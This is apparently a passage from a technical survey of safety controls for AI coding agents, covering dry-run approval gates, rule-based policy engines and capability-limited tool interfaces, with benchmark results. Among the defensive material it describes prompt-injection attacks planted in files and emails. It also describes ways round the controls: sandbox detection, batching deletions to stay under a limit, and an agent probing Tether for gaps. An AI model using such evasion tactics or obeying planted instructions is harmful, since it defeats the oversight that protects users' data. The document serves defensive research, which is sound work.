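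The YoloFS filesystem keeps a single map of where each file's current contents are, and a journal of every change to the map. A snapshot is just a mark in the journal. If the agent later writes to a file that existed at the snapshot, YoloFS creates a new version and keeps the old one. To restore a snapshot, YoloFS rebuilds the map from the journal. The abandoned changes stay in the journal, so the user can see what went wrong and the agent can reverse a mistaken undo.

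### How CAPER judges a command

CAPER, the system from Wu and colleagues that bases approval on a command's effects, uses held runs. In one of their tests, an agent runs `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and supposedly checks its dependencies. CAPER deals with it like this:

1. It takes a snapshot of the container, the isolated environment that holds the project. The container has no network access.
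2. It runs the command under strace, a Linux tool that logs what a program asks the operating system to do, and holds back the output from the agent.
3. It reduces the log to a short effects report, in this case from 165 KB to 3.4 KB. The report says that the script read `.env`, a file that usually contains passwords, and tried to reach the network. No files changed.
4. A separate language model receives the user's task, the conversation so far, the command and the report. It blocks the command because a dependency check has no need to read passwords and contact outside addresses.
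5. CAPER restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason. If the model had allowed the command, CAPER would have kept the container as it was and passed on the output.

An allowed command doesn't run again, so the code that the approver judged is the code that takes effect.

The report keeps only lasting changes to files, attempted connections, output, and reads of files that hold credentials. For small text files, it includes the changed lines. It also shows how many events were left out and whether the command timed out, so the approver can tell when the evidence is incomplete. Both CAPER and Tether, which relies on written rules, run commands in isolation.

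### What CAPER stopped

Wu and colleagues ran their main test on SABER, a benchmark of ordinary development requests in which the obvious way to do the job causes harm. *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) judges a run by the agent's actions and the state of the workspace afterwards, so an agent gets no credit for merely sounding careful. The test used the 682 tasks that need only a shell. In some, a file contains planted instructions. In others, the agent is likely to make a mistake, or the user asks for something that the workspace shows to be dangerous.

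They also built 102 tasks in which a harmless request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. The destructive code is in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also has a harmless version, with the same request and command but a tool that does only what it should. The pairs show whether a gate detects the destructive code or treats both versions alike.

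| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on hidden-damage tasks | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No approval | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| CAPER | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Three models that judge the text of requests and commands did no better than auto mode on either test. Auto mode ran in Claude Code and CAPER ran in a simpler harness, but Wu and colleagues also tested CAPER in Claude Code in place of the built-in check. Both checks used the same OpenAI model as judge. With the built-in check, 14.8% of the SABER tasks and 62.7% of the hidden-damage tasks ended in harm. With CAPER in its place, the shares were 10.0% and 6.9%. The drop on the hidden-damage tasks is good evidence that seeing the effects made the difference.

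Part of CAPER's gain on SABER came from the agent completing fewer tasks. It safely completed 48.6% of them with CAPER, compared with 57.4% without any approval, and it refused or stopped to ask in 19.1% instead of 9.1%. Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's scoring, which had counted some harmless commands as harmful. Under the original scoring, CAPER still had the lowest harm rate, at 9.0% compared with at least 16.0% for the other six systems.

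CAPER did worst on tasks where the danger was destroying data. Harm occurred in 14.3% of these tasks with CAPER and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of one task. The user may have asked for a deletion, so seeing it happen doesn't show whether it is right.

### Why predicted effects weren't enough

Running every command in a snapshot is a lot of trouble if a model can simply read the code and say what it will do. Wu and colleagues tested this by giving the same approver different evidence on the hidden-damage tasks:

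| What the approver saw | Harm | Harmless twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Observed effects without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |

A model made the prediction by reading the command and following its file references up to three levels deep. This reduced harm about as much as observation did (the gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks), but the approver still blocked 63 of the 102 harmless twins. It blocked every twin whose tool was a compiled program, which the predicting model couldn't read, and nearly half of those whose tool was a plain script, which the model could read. Wu and colleagues think the approver blocked so many because predictions left it uncertain.

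Almost every command in everyday work is harmless, so a gate that wrongly blocks 62% of harmless commands would be unusable, however much harm it prevented. Seeing a command's effects in a dry run helps mainly because it lets the approver allow the harmless ones.

Including the changed lines in the report mattered for overwritten files. If a tool replaces a source file with the single line `// removed`, a report without those lines shows only that the file got smaller.

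### Letting the agent correct itself

After each command, YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. All changes stay in a staging area until the end of the session, when the user reviews them and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit anything itself. YoloFS also asks the user before a command opens a file outside the permitted folders, because once a command has read a password, nobody can undo that.

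Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the damage went through in ten, and in the other the agent asked the user first. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. In one of those eight, a formatting tool rewrote two source files and deleted two documents. The agent restored the snapshot, then read the script to find out why.

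In the other three tasks, the agent detected the damage but treated it as part of the task. For example, it treated a deployment script as normal when the script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The user could still have rejected the change at the final review, but these tests used an automated driver in place of the user, so they didn't measure how many people would have noticed the damage.

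On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. With YoloFS, it asked the user an average of 0.4 questions per task, down from 0.9. Codex also averaged 0.4, because it asks only when a command has to leave its sandbox.

Wu and colleagues got worse results when they rebuilt the agent's side of YoloFS for their 102 tasks. Harm occurred in only three of the 66 tasks where the agent went back to a snapshot, but in 33 of the 36 where it never did. They conclude that the judgement has to be made before the commit and from outside the agent. An agent that has just run a command to finish a task tends to see the result as progress. Undoing also led the agent to fail the task more often. It safely completed 22.5% of tasks, compared with 60.8% under CAPER, which reports what was wrong with the command.

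The comparison is a little unfair to YoloFS. Wu and colleagues scored the staged files before any user had reviewed them, and their version lacked the questions about sensitive files that might have prevented some of the leaks on SABER. CAPER's approver was also a different model from the agent. When Wu and colleagues replaced it with a weaker one, harm under CAPER rose to 33.3%, close to the 35.3% for YoloFS, so an outside approver evidently needs to be a capable model.

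### Asking once, at the commit

CAPER makes a decision after every command. Zhao's Aegis OS lets the agent edit files and run tests in a copy-on-write workspace without approval, and requests approval before the agent merges its work into the real project. A proxy limits network access to listed sites.

Zhao applied several approval rules to the logs of 52 real coding sessions, which contained 28,087 tool calls. Asking for approval before every change would have produced about 288 prompts per session, and asking at each commit would have produced about 27. Leases, which approve further commits in advance for a limited time, would have reduced the number to six. A lease doesn't cover files that run automatically, such as build scripts, because an agent under an attacker's control could use them to run code on the user's computer after the merge.

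Each of these prompts covers much more work. Zhao assumed that a person needs five seconds per prompt, but nobody can review an afternoon's changes in five seconds. A lease removes even that review for most commits. This may be acceptable for source code, which can still go through the project's normal code review, but a deletion from a customer database gets no comparable review afterward.

### Effects that leave the sandbox

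A rollback restores only what the system controls. If a command sends an email or changes a record on another company's server, restoring the container won't undo that. CAPER therefore turns off the network and reports attempted connections. Wu and colleagues suggest that a working deployment could instead send the traffic to a recording proxy, which would return placeholder responses. SABER also simulates its network services, but its simulated services and containers don't fully reproduce a production system.

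*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts file changes in a separate workspace, as usual, and holds messages and requests to outside services in an outbox until the agent has finished. It then checks everything together before releasing any of it, which can reveal problems that no single step shows. For example, an agent may read a log containing a secret, summarise it and prepare to post the summary to a chat channel. Each step looks reasonable, but together they could expose the secret. In another of the paper's cases, a cleanup command stayed inside the permitted folder but would have deleted far more files than the limit allowed, so Cordon cancelled it.

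The outbox works well for messages that need no reply. If the agent needs to book a flight and then use the booking number, it can't continue until the request has actually been sent. After that, Cordon can record what happened and help with compensation, but it can't undo the request.

### Changes between the trial and the commit

The data can change between a dry run and the commit, as it can after any other approval. Web pages can change even in the seconds a model takes to decide where to click, so *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) proposes checking the page again just before the action.

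In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared several guards for handling changes that occur between an agent's check and its write. They tested the guards on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, by forcing such changes into that gap. In one example, an agent is about to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. If someone adds a note to the audit record first, it makes no difference to the promotion, but it does matter if the snapshot fails a new validation.

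| Guard | Unsafe writes | Blocked after a harmless change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Check first, then write regardless | 45.5% | – |
| Write only if the record's version number is the same | 0% | 80% |
| Write only if the safety conditions still hold | 0% | 0% |

The experiment caused a collision on purpose, so the 45.5% doesn't estimate how often this goes wrong in practice. But the figure was the same with no check at all, so checking early gave no protection. Testing the conditions as part of the write took 0.19 milliseconds, compared with 0.10 for the version number.

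The third guard protects only against dangers written into its conditions. Zheng and colleagues tried five that the conditions didn't mention, and the guard stopped none of them. They also found that the harness should store the version number, because models sometimes wrote down the wrong one. When the guard used the model's number, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

For files, Aegis OS compares the version the agent started from, the agent's edited version and the original as it now stands. It combines changes to different lines, but cancels the whole commit if the same line was changed in both the agent's version and the original. Edits to different lines can still conflict, such as when one agent renames a function and another adds a call to the old name. Running the compiler on the merged code before the commit caught this kind of conflict in all ten trials.

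### Second runs and copied data

A program tried on a copy may behave differently when it runs for real, a risk that a held run avoids. If `cleanup.py` calculates "three years ago" from today's date, it will select more accounts tomorrow than it did in the trial. A malicious program might also detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, or set up damage that happens later. Wu and colleagues list both tactics as weaknesses of CAPER, which observes each command only once. They didn't test it against an attacker who knew how it worked.

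A copy of production data contains the same customer records as the original, and an agent with access to it can leak them just as easily, so the copy needs the same protection. Many companies replace sensitive values in their test data with invented ones, which can hide a bug from the trial. If the replacement tool also filled in the empty login dates, for example, the trial would delete the right 1,200 accounts, but the real run would delete 1,500.

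The time that dry runs take is modest by comparison:

| System | Measured cost |
| --- | --- |
| CAPER | 0.5 s for an allowed command and 1.5 s for a blocked one, plus about 3.2 s for the model's decision |
| YoloFS | File reading and writing within about 2% of normal speed, and 3.5 s to commit over 100,000 files |
| Cordon | About 4 ms to roll back, but a start-up time that grows with the workspace because it copies the files |

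CAPER reviewed about ten commands per SABER task, which adds up to nearly 40 seconds. The model spends most of that time deciding, and it took just as long to decide without the effects report.

### The account cleanup in a dry run

CAPER couldn't evaluate `cleanup.py` as it stands, because the script has to connect to the production database and the container has no network. The effects report would show only a failed connection. If the company allowed the connection, the deletions would be permanent, because restoring the container doesn't restore a database outside it.

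Most databases can hold the changes themselves in a transaction, which hides a program's changes from other users until the program commits them. The harness could have the script delete the accounts inside a transaction, record which ones are gone, and roll back. It should roll back before asking anyone for approval, because the database locks those rows while the transaction is open, and a customer whose login date needs updating might be unable to sign in until the approver responds.

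A count of 1,500 deletions alone would help a model approver no more than it would help the employee, since neither would know to expect 1,200. In one of CAPER's tests, a database shrank from 32 KB to 20 KB during what should have been a simple update, and the approver correctly blocked the command. A cleanup is supposed to shrink the database, so a drop in size wouldn't indicate a problem here.

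Someone could get an expected number by counting the old accounts separately, for instance by querying the database directly for login dates before the cutoff. SQL doesn't count an empty date as earlier than the cutoff, so this query would return 1,200. They would know from the difference of 300 that something was wrong, but not what.

Grouping the accounts by the reason they matched, as in the invented approval prompt, tells them more, especially if the table also counts the accounts that the script would keep:

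| Last login | Script would delete | Script would keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than three years ago | 1,200 | 0 |
| Within the last three years | 0 | 38,500 |
| No date recorded | 300 | 0 |

The harness could produce such a table for every field the script uses to select accounts, with a separate line for empty values, so nobody would have to foresee this mistake. An approver would see that the script deletes every account without a date and could ask whoever maintains the login records whether that is right.

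If the employee approves the list after leaving out the 300, the final deletion should test each account again:

```sql
DELETE FROM accounts
WHERE id IN (SELECT id FROM approved_accounts)
  AND last_login < :cutoff;
```

A customer who signed in after the dry run would then keep their account. The last line would also have saved the 300 accounts if the employee had missed them, because of how SQL treats empty dates. But an agent writing this line might well substitute the earliest possible date for an empty one again, as it did in the script.

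## Policy engines that allow or deny by written rules

A condition in the deletion query protects customers only as long as the agent leaves it there. A policy engine stores such conditions as written rules outside the agent's code and applies them to every action. Like a scanner, it gives the same result each time for the same input.

### How an engine reaches a decision

When the agent proposes an action, the harness holds it and sends the engine a short description of the actor, the operation, the target and any relevant context, such as the time or an earlier approval. The engine compares the description with its rules and returns "allow", "deny" or, in some systems, "ask", which refers the action to a person.

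Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, describe an open-source language for such rules that Amazon uses in its cloud services. AWS now also uses it for agents, by applying Cedar rules to all the tool calls that pass through its gateway. Here is an invented Cedar rule about volumes, the storage units in the PocketOS incident:

```
permit (
  principal in Team::"agents",
  action == Action::"deleteVolume",
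  resource
)
when { resource.environment == "staging" };
```

The principal is the actor and the resource is the target. If an agent asks to delete a staging volume, every part of the rule matches and the engine allows the deletion. If it asks to delete a production volume, the condition fails, so the rule doesn't apply. The engine then denies the deletion because no other rule permits it, which is called default-deny.

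A colleague might later add a broad rule that lets agents do anything to any volume, perhaps to get a stuck job running, and that rule would permit the production deletion. The organisation can guard against this with a `forbid` rule that covers deletions in production. In Cedar, a matching `forbid` rule overrides every `permit` rule, regardless of their order. This is known as deny-overrides.

The engine's input must also include the environment a volume belongs to. The PocketOS agent's request didn't name the environment, so the hosting company's system would have had to look it up and pass it to the engine. If the company's record is wrong, the engine will return the same wrong decision every time.

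If a rule reads a field that the target doesn't have, the evaluation fails and Cedar ignores the rule, according to *How We Built Cedar* (2024). Ignoring a `permit` rule is safe because Cedar denies by default, but ignoring a `forbid` rule can let a dangerous action through. Cedar therefore has a validator that checks rules before anyone uses them and rejects any rule that reads an optional field without first testing whether the field exists.

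### Fixed rules for single calls

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son. Any transfer triggers the rule, which checks whether the recipient is a verified family member. If not, the harness asks the user to confirm. The agent can therefore pay the son without confirmation, but would need it to pay a new colleague called Bob. A rule can also stop the agent, make it reconsider or run a prepared action instead.

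Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run 422 Python programs, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two of the categories, but those programs didn't contain the fault the agent had been told to write. Without those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and allowed 58 of them as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the result is weak evidence of how well the rules would catch risks that nobody has described.

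The checks examine the program's source text, such as whether it runs the `rm` command, so they have the same weakness as command filters. A check for database deletions would flag `cleanup.py`, but it would also flag a correct version of the script.

### Rules written for each task

Some actions can't be handled well by a fixed rule, because whether to allow them depends on what the user asked for. An agent needs to send email if the user asked it to reply to a colleague, but if the user asked only for a summary of the inbox, any outgoing email is suspicious and may result from a prompt injection.

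*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a system in which a separate model writes rules for each request. The model receives the request and information that the developer trusts, such as a list of email addresses. It never sees the contents of emails, so an instruction planted in one can't change the rules. Ordinary code then enforces the rules. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer urgent work emails. The rules let the agent send email from the user's address to company addresses, with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. Each rule comes with a reason in plain English.

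The agent completed an average of 14.0 of 20 office tasks without rules, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion. Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email asking the agent to forward all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had asked it only to sort emails. Conseca blocked the forwarding except when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

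Because the policy model doesn't see the emails, it can't know which actions the agent will need to take if the user asks it to do whatever the manager's latest email requests.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) lets the rules change as the agent learns more. In one example, the user asks the agent to follow a to-do list in an email, and at first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, sent to the user on Slack, so a model proposes rules that also allow reading emails and posting to Slack. When the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the model proposes limiting posts to that recipient.

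Progent treats these two updates differently. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, an update from P to P′ is a narrowing when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a logical formula, checks whether the new rules would allow any call that the old ones would not. If there is none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise the update is an expansion and needs approval. In tests, 6% of updates were expansions.

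In the main test, on AgentDojo, a benchmark that adds prompt injections to everyday tasks, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The solver's check can't have caused this drop, because the researchers had set Progent to approve every expansion, as a careless user might. The rules written at the start of each task reduced the share to 2.5% without any updates. Most of these attacks evidently failed because they needed a tool call that the user's task didn't. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the first rules and every expansion.

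*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that text planted in a tool's output could lead the model to loosen Progent's rules. With the solver's check, that update would have to be approved first, so the protection depends on whoever approves it.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the request "refund the person who sent me money last week" to explain why judging each of an agent's calls separately isn't enough. A list of allowed tools would have to include `send_money`, and the agent could then send any amount to anyone. A rule written in advance can't name the right recipient and amount, because the agent learns them only when it reads the account history.

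A Sapien policy describes a permitted sequence of calls and can refer to the results of earlier ones. In outline, the policy for the refund would look like this:

```
list_transactions@history .
  send_money(recipient=PREDICATE(paid_me_last_week),
             amount=PREDICATE(matches_a_payment))
```

The agent has to list the transactions first, and Sapien saves the result as `history`. The two predicates are small Python functions that compare the proposed recipient and amount with that record. An attacker who takes over the agent could no longer send the money to their own account, unless they had paid the user in the past week. But if two people had sent money that week, the policy would allow a refund to either.

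In Sapien, a model writes the policy from the user's request and the tools' documentation. If the request refers to instructions elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page, Sapien can leave a gap in the policy and fill it once the agent has fetched those instructions.

Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They did this for AgentDojo and for Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with real applications. They didn't measure how often a particular attack fooled a model.

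| Test | Attacks | Ruled out by a list of allowed tools | Ruled out by Sapien |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 per model | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Part of Toolathlon, four models | 40 per model | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The 85.0% is 34 attacks out of 40, so the gap between models on Toolathlon could partly be chance.

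The agents completed nearly as many tasks as before. On AgentDojo they finished between one and five fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the smaller part of Toolathlon they succeeded in 43 of 80 runs, compared with 45 without a policy. With Sapien, the average task on the full Toolathlon benchmark took 679 seconds instead of 548, mostly because writing the policy took time.

Some tasks failed because the model had written the policy without seeing the data. One rule, for example, required "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". The attacks that remained possible mostly altered content. If the user asks for a summary of interview feedback, the agent has to write a file, and Sapien can't reliably detect whether that file calls a rejected candidate a "strong hire".

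Sapien is also a poor fit for runtime code. It can check the arguments of `send_money`, but a tool that runs any Python program has only one important argument, the program itself. Tiffany and colleagues disabled Toolathlon's Python tool for all the agents they tested.

### Tether and the three-step upload

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, apply rules to what a command does when it runs, so they don't need to predict this from its text. For each command, Tether goes through four steps:

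1. Like CAPER, it runs the command in isolation, here in a copy-on-write workspace, and records its requests to the operating system (system calls). A proxy holds any network request.
2. It translates the record into simple actions, such as `read`, `copy`, `delete` and `uploadNet`. There are 11 kinds.
3. It checks these actions against the rules.
4. If the rules allow all of them, it keeps the file changes and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

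Tether also labels every file Public, Internal, Sensitive or Secret, in rising order of sensitivity. In the paper's main example, `servers.csv`, which holds a company's inventory, is Sensitive, and `report.txt`, a harmless status report, is Public. One rule allows uploads to an outside site only from Public files.

| Step | What the agent does | Label of `report.txt` afterwards | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
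| 1 | Uploads `report.txt` to GitHub | Public | Allow |
| 2 | Copies `servers.csv` over `report.txt` | Sensitive | Allow |
| 3 | Uploads `report.txt` to GitHub | Sensitive | Deny |

The agent issues the same command in steps 1 and 3, so a rule based only on the command has to allow both uploads or deny both. Tether can distinguish them because the copy in step 2 transferred the label of `servers.csv` to the report.

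The agent could also read the inventory and type it into a new file. Tether therefore keeps a label T for everything the agent has read so far. When the agent reads a file with label *f*, T becomes max(T, *f*). When the agent then writes to a file with label *g*, that file's label becomes max(*g*, T).

AWS takes earlier steps into account differently, through an extension of Cedar called Dogwood. Its rules can depend on what the agent has already done, according to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026). Sistla and colleagues object that Dogwood keeps no labels on files, so a rule can track data only through a fixed number of copies. Tether's labels persist through any number of copies.

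System calls don't show which data ended up where, so if a script reads a Sensitive file and then writes another file, Tether marks the second file Sensitive too, even if the two are unrelated.

### What the proofs cover

Sistla and colleagues wrote Tether's rules in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. They proved seven properties of the rules they used in their tests. One is that if the agent starts without Secret data, no Secret data enters its working memory, however many actions it takes.

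That proof uses induction on the number of allowed actions. At the start, T is at most Sensitive. The rules deny any read of a file labelled Secret, so an allowed read has *f* ≤ Sensitive, and max(T, *f*) is still at most Sensitive. A similar rule covers data from the network, and no other action raises T. Each allowed action therefore preserves the property, so it holds after any number of them. The other properties include that Secret data stays on the local network and that nothing reaches a blocked host.

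These proofs are about the simplified actions, which Tether has to infer correctly. Early versions missed some ways of moving data, such as hard links, which give one file a second name. Sistla and colleagues had an agent try to get around Tether on ten tasks and fixed the gaps it found. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions.

### Tether compared with auto mode

The main test replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, and in some runs it also had a harmful one. Sistla and colleagues gave the same runs to Claude Code's auto mode, once with its default rules and once with Tether's rules added to its instructions.

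| Check | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto mode with Tether's rules | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

With Tether's rules in its instructions, auto mode blocked fewer harmless runs than Tether did, but it missed 37 attacks. It sometimes allowed requests to hosts that weren't on the permitted list it had been given. Neither version of auto mode detected attacks hidden inside scripts.

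The last column counts whole runs, each with many commands, so it can't be compared with the 0.4% of single calls that auto mode wrongly blocked in Anthropic's own test. Of Tether's 74 blocks, 50 were for changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, and 7 were for contacting hosts that the task hadn't listed. Sistla and colleagues consider those 57 blocks correct. The other 17, or 1.1% of the harmless runs, were for commands such as a text search across the whole disk, which opens secret files along with everything else.

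Sistla and colleagues refined the rules by trying them on runs from the same benchmarks on which Tether got its perfect score, so it would probably do worse on other work.

The 344 harmful runs also include only those in which Tether could follow every action. Among the other runs that the researchers could replay, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other required a judgement about content, such as whether an edit to a permitted file was malicious. A further 36.3% and 71.5% used databases or background programs. Tether can block these outright, but it can't yet follow data through them.

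### Reviewing the rules instead of the code

A rule exists before the actions it governs and stays the same between sessions, so an organisation can review it, test it and release it in stages, which it can't do with a script the agent just wrote. According to AWS, this works at scale only if the rules are easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour.

Suppose an engineer wants to stop agents from deleting more than 100 production accounts an hour without approval. The engineer submits the rule for merging, and a colleague reads a diff of a few lines. If the engineer is rewriting an existing rule, a solver can also check whether its meaning has changed. Cutler and colleagues give an example from a to-do list application, where everyone may view their own lists and everyone except interns may create them. The solver found that a rewrite that looked equivalent would leave an intern unable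 to view any lists. Such checks took 75 milliseconds on average.

The engineer can then run the rule on past actions. The engine needs only descriptions of the old tool calls, so the test deletes nothing. If the rule would have stopped 30 of the last 2,000 sessions, someone can read those 30 and see how many were harmless. This gives a fair estimate of false blocks but a poor estimate of misses, because few past sessions will contain a harmful deletion. The engineer can add invented examples to test for misses. Old logs also don't show what the agent would have done after a denial, and the agent might have found another way to delete the accounts.

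When an engineer releases a rule, the engine can at first only record what it would have denied, then enforce the rule for one team, and later for everyone. If the rule blocks too much, the engineer can restore the previous version immediately.

Rules that a model writes for each task lose most of these advantages. A Sapien policy contains Python functions that a model wrote moments earlier, so it is runtime code too. The organisation can review the model's instructions and test the model on old requests, but nobody has seen the next policy it will write. Conseca can show each policy to the user for approval, but this brings back the problems of human approval.

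A sensible compromise is to put fixed rules above the ones written for the task. Progent can apply the organisation's rules first, so that the task's rules can't permit anything the organisation forbids. A badly written task policy can then do harm only within limits that someone has reviewed.

A model can also draft the fixed rules before release. In *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes rules from tool descriptions, harmless runs and earlier failures. A solver searches for cases that would break a stated safety requirement, administrators confirm the result, and the rules then stay fixed. In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a program, which must pass automated tests and a formal proof before it takes effect.

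Both systems still use a model while the agent is working to supply some of the facts the rules need, such as whether an address came from an untrusted email. If the model gets one of these facts wrong, a correct rule will give the wrong answer.

### The work of writing good rules

Writing good rules takes a lot of work. Sistla and colleagues note that the security community needed about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux. Their own policy has 24 rules and many exceptions, and they used a language model to help write it. They also had to set file labels and permitted hosts for individual tasks, based on the task descriptions.

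People who find rules tiresome tend to write loose ones, such as the `python:*` rule in Claude Code. An organisation that blocks too much ordinary work will probably end up with similarly loose exceptions.

A model can do some of this work. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the AgentSpec rules after seeing a tenth of the risky cases, they caught 87% of the risky code, not far below the hand-written rules. But neither a model nor a solver can add a requirement that nobody has thought of. For example, a proof that agents never send customer data to an outside host doesn't stop an agent from deleting a customer's account by mistake.

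It makes sense to start with a few rules about serious and irreversible harm, such as deleting production data, switching off logs or sending customer records outside the company. These rules apply to almost every task, so they are worth reviewing and testing.

### The account cleanup under a policy engine

If the engine receives only the command `python cleanup.py`, it can't count deletions. Tether would notice the connection to the database, but the strict version of its rules would block that connection for a correct script too. The number of accounts has to come from a dry run or from the database itself. The engineer's limit could then look like this:

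```
forbid (
  principal in Team::"agents",
  action == Action::"deleteAccounts",
  resource == Database::"production"
)
when { context.deletedThisHour + context.count > 100 }
unless { context.approved };
```

The script would delete 1,500 accounts, so the engine denies it until someone approves. That gives the 300 customers with no login date a chance, but the rule has no information about whether the selection is right:

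| Script | Accounts deleted | Deleted by mistake | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct cleanup | 1,200 | 0 | Needs approval |
| The agent's cleanup | 1,500 | 300 | Needs approval |
| A smaller faulty script | 80 | 80 | Allow, if no others that hour |

The agent might also respond to the denial by deleting the accounts in batches. At 100 an hour, it could delete all 1,500 within 15 hours without needing approval. A limit on the whole task would prevent this.

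A rule about individual accounts could catch the mistake itself. Suppose the only rule that lets agents delete an account has this condition:

```
when { resource has lastLogin &&
       resource.lastLogin < context.cutoff }
```

The 300 accounts have no login date, so the rule doesn't permit their deletion and the engine denies it by default. If a broad rule instead permitted deletions and a `forbid` rule protected accounts with a recent login, the engine would let the agent delete the 300 accounts because they have no recent login on record.

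This works only if the engine receives each account as a separate target, which requires a narrower tool than a shell, and reads the login date from the database. If the script supplied the date, it would send `date.min`, and the engine would allow all 300 deletions.

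## Tool interfaces that limit what the agent's code can do

`cleanup.py` logs in to the database with rights to change any account, although its task concerns only the old ones. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that a program has all the permissions of the user who started it and can act on a file or row just by naming it. The alternative is to start the program with no permissions and give it only the capabilities its task needs. A program whose only capability is to deactivate accounts can't delete or export them, whatever its code contains.

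Ambient authority is especially risky for agents. The harness has the user's permissions, but the model chooses what to use them on, and its context may contain text from an attacker. Capabilities limit the damage even if nobody detects the attack.

### CapScope's permissions for each agent

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, describe CapScope, which gives every agent in a coding task its own capabilities. They define a capability as a pair

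Cap[*e*, *φ*],

where *e* is an effect type (read, write or execute) and *φ* is a condition on the arguments. The harness permits a tool call only if the agent holds a capability with the same effect type and the call's arguments meet its condition.

In their example, a developer asks for a fix to some failing tests. The main agent has one sub-agent, the runner, run the tests and another, the patcher, edit the code. The runner holds two capabilities:

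- Cap[read, the path is inside `tests/`]
- Cap[execute, the command starts with `pytest`]

The runner first asks to read `tests/test_auth.py`. The harness permits the call because its effect type is "read" and the path is inside `tests/`. The runner then runs the tests, including a file that an attacker planted. This file prints a fake notice that the key for signing logins has changed, with an instruction to write a new one to `src/auth/keys.py`. If the runner follows the instruction, the harness refuses the call because its effect type is "write" and the runner has no write capability. The patcher may write to `src/`, so the attack could have worked if the patcher had read the notice.

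Before any agent opens a file, a separate model call predicts which capabilities the whole task will need, using only the user's request and the names of the project's files. Ordinary code checks the prediction and sets it as the upper limit for the task. Sub-agents can only receive capabilities within that limit, and text that an agent reads later can't raise it.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope on five small Python bugs, with an attack planted in one of five places.

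| Permissions | Attack succeeded | Bug fixed | Average time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambient authority | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The list of forbidden actions hardly helped, because the attacks were requests for ordinary steps such as editing a project file. The shared policy had to allow every agent any action that at least one of them needed. CapScope's median time was 208 seconds, and its average includes five runs that reached the 15-minute limit. The test used only one model, so the size of the improvement could differ considerably with others.

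### Code with no other way out

CapScope checks each tool call separately. An agent can also write a whole program, with loops and conditions, and run it in an interpreter that has no file or network access of its own. The program can affect things outside the interpreter only by calling the few functions that the harness supplies. The agent can write any code, but a line that tries to open a network connection fails.

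Varda and Pai's *Code Mode* describes Cloudflare's version of this approach, which builds on MCP (Model Context Protocol), an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools.

1. The harness gets the list of tools from each MCP server and converts them into functions in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript.
2. The model receives the definitions of these functions and a single tool, which runs code.
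3. The code runs in an isolate, a small JavaScript interpreter that starts in a few milliseconds. The usual functions for reaching the internet produce an error there.
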